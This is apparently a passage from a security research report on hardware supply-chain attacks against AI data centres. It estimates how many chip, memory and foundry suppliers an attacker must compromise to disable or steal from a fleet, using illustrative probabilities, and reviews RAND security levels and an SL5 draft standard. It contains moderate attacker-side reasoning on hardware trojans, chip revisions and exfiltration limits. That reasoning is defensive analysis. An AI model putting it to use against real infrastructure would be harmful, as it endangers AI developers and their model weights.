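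Revenue adds another distortion. Newer stacks cost more than older ones, so a supplier that sells mostly HBM4 can have a larger share of revenue than of stacks. A developer can avoid these problems by counting the memory brands in its own machines, and GPU management software can often report the brand.

### Independent and common causes in figures

A cut set gives the number of suppliers an attacker must compromise but not how likely that is. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose an attacker has a chance $p = 0.01$ of compromising each of three memory makers. If the three attempts are independent, the chance of compromising all three is

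$$p^3 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. The chance of compromising at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^3 \approx 0.03.$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a common cause, such as an equipment vendor whose software update reaches all three. Engineers who study nuclear plants use a simple formula for this, the beta-factor model, in which $\beta$ is the share of the risk that comes from the common cause. The chance that all three fall is then approximately

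$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3 = 0.001 + 0.0000007 \approx 0.001.$$

The common cause makes the complete compromise about a thousand times more likely. Nearly all of the result comes from the first term, so adding a fourth memory maker with the same exposure would barely change it. Even if the common cause accounted for only 1% of each firm's risk, the complete compromise would still be about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the risks were independent. The chance that at least one firm is compromised drops slightly, from 0.030 to 0.028, because some of the compromises now happen together.

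The common cause in memory adds little to the risk for the all-Nvidia fleet as a whole, though. If every firm in the tables has a 1% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 2.97% chance of disabling the fleet through at least one of Nvidia, TSMC and ASPEED. Including the common cause in memory raises that to 3.07%. Having several suppliers in one layer gives little protection when a single firm in another layer can do the same harm.

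If we use the same figures and treat the firms as independent, the chance of disabling the mixed fleet is about 1%, compared with 3% for the all-Nvidia and Ascend fleets. For theft when the attacker has no existing way to get data out, the chance is 4.9% for the mixed fleet and 2% for each of the other two. Giving TSMC and ASPEED the same 1% is arbitrary, so these results are useful only for comparing the structure of the fleets.

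Real values of $p$ are unavailable. Few buyers look for foundry trojans, so the lack of confirmed cases puts no useful upper limit on the chance. The companies keep most details of their internal security private. The chance also depends on who attacks and for how long, so no supplier has a single value of $p$.

Expert estimates haven't filled the gap. For a study of model theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people and asked them to rate the feasibility of various attacks from 1 to 5. Opinions on supply chain attacks varied widely, and the scores assumed a target with only basic security. Many of the national security experts also said that most attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A forecast based only on published cases would therefore be too low, but nobody without knowledge of the unpublished cases can say by how much.

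### Grading the five premises

The argument for worrying about fleet-wide compromise had five premises, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

There is good evidence that few firms make the accelerators and memory, but weaker evidence that this is true of small parts. Even the maker of the management controller in Google's and Amazon's servers isn't public.

The premise that each firm can alter what it makes holds for chip designers, foundries and memory makers, only partly for equipment makers, and not for suppliers of film or glass cloth. The premise has only moderate support. The A2 trojan was built into a real chip, but in a tiny processor, and no public experiment shows a foundry employee finding the right wires in a modern accelerator.

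The premise that the buyer would not notice a compromise is strong for an AI developer without the layout file and weaker for a chip designer, which can compare a die with its layout. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Their conclusion supports the premise for attackers of that kind.

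A single change can reach every chip of a given design, but a fleet usually contains several designs. The fourth premise is therefore sound for one generation of accelerator but weak for a whole fleet.

The last premise, that the attacker can use the change, is strongly supported for a hidden timer that disables chips, less strongly for theft where the developer controls outgoing data, and only weakly for subtle control of a frontier model.

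Taken together, the premises make a good case that one compromised designer or foundry could disable a large part of a fleet.

### Chip revisions

An attacker would have to keep a trojan working through every revision of a chip, which is a serious problem for an intruder at a foundry. Designers often fix a fault by changing only some of the wiring layers, because new masks for every layer are expensive. The foundry then receives new data for those layers, without the intruder's wires. Added logic cells might survive in the transistor layers but no longer connect to anything. A change in doping could survive because it needs no new wires.

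An intruder who alters chip layouts would need a new trojan for each GPU generation. If a fleet contained three generations and the intruder had an independent 80% chance of altering each layout, the chance of altering all three would be about 51%. An intruder at the designer would have an easier task, because engineers reuse circuit code from one generation to the next. A trojan in a reused block could carry over without further work, unless someone rewrote or carefully reviewed the block.

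The objection is therefore strong against a plan to disable a whole fleet through the foundry. It is weaker against theft, which requires compromising only one generation that holds the weights. It is also weak for a training run on the newest accelerators, which are usually all of one generation. A patient attacker could also have enough time. In the Tokyo Electron case, one engineer used colleagues' accounts at TSMC for about a year.

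### Discovery of a trojan

Another objection is that one discovery would expose the whole campaign. Every altered chip would contain the same circuit, so anyone who found it in one GPU would know where to look in the others. If 50 customers each had an independent 2% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%. Discovery could destroy the supplier's business and waste years of the attacker's work.

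This should deter many attackers, most of all a company's own managers, who have the most to lose. It should also deter a spy agency that wants to steal from the same fleet for years, because each use creates new traffic that someone might notice.

Discovering a trojan doesn't repair the chips, and replacing a fleet takes many months. A developer that found one in all its GPUs might have to choose between running machines it no longer trusted and shutting them down, which would achieve much of what the attacker wanted. The discovery also might not identify the culprit, since the designer, a circuit-block seller, a software vendor and the foundry could all come under suspicion.

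Exposure matters least to a government that plans to use the trojan once, for example at the start of a war. The circuit can stay inactive until then, so only an inspection could reveal it, and the government may not mind if it is discovered afterwards. The risk of exposure makes an attack less likely overall, but it may not deter such a government, which is the attacker with the most resources.

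### How security standards treat hardware suppliers

Much of the work on securing AI data centres uses five security levels that RAND defined, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states. At SL3, a developer buys hardware from reputable, independent suppliers that nobody has accused of espionage. SL4 requires source-code audits of all hardware, and RAND describes GPUs and network cards as "a particularly large gap". At SL5, the developer either develops hardware itself or buys from a very short list of highly trusted providers. RAND considered that level impossible to reach in 2024.

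These rules concern the quality of suppliers more than their number. They also don't fully settle where the foundry stands. Google could say it develops the TPU internally, but TSMC would still fabricate it.

RAND counts something similar, asking for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail. If three layers depended on chips from TSMC, one compromise there might defeat all three. A developer that took the rule literally would have to trace the suppliers behind every layer, although RAND doesn't state this explicitly.

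RAND's study covers only the theft of weights. Its example of a hardware limit at SL4 lets out data equal to at most 5% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take 20 years. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is about 1.6 kilobytes per second. This could turn theft into an attack that needs two suppliers, but it wouldn't help against disabling or corruption. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, again lists supply chain attacks among the ways to steal a model.

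In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later draft on the highest level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover all three harms. They wrote it for a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. They warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can "bypass all other security mechanisms". They tell developers to diversify suppliers to eliminate single points of failure where feasible, and to take other precautions where the market offers too few suppliers. That exception would apply to almost everyone for frontier compute dies.

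The draft also calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check whether memory isolation works, whether the chip can prove its identity and whether it rejects unsigned firmware. A chip containing a trojan with a rare trigger could pass all of them. The draft also calls for data to stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, which would keep network and host suppliers from reading the weights, but the accelerator's designer and foundry could still read them.

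Thiergart and colleagues set a number of suppliers in one place, the connections between sites. These need two encryption devices in a row from different companies, a practice taken from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". An attacker must then defeat both to read the traffic, unless the devices share a chip or a foundry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* takes a related approach for a gateway that records what enters and leaves a cluster. Optical splitters let observers watch the components they don't trust, so no single processor has to be trusted by both sides.

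IAPS treats hardware supply chain attacks as one of three neglected threats to AI data centres, partly because responsibility for defence is spread across many vendors. It wants governments to map Chinese-made components. Such a map could reveal that the same government is behind several parts, but it wouldn't show that Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC. IAPS acknowledges that products from other countries may also be vulnerable.

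Official standards are at an early stage. According to the law-firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres covers threats to the hardware supply chain. NIST (2026) also scheduled talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 at a July workshop.

None of this work appears to count how many suppliers an attacker would have to compromise to reach a whole fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* has some of the data needed but leaves out network chips and host processors. The information is also scattered. Thummala and colleagues note that component suppliers, board makers and integrators each control a different part of a device's life and that none sees all of it. An AI developer could list the chips in its own racks but would need its suppliers' help to find out who prepared the masks, checked the layouts and loaded the keys.
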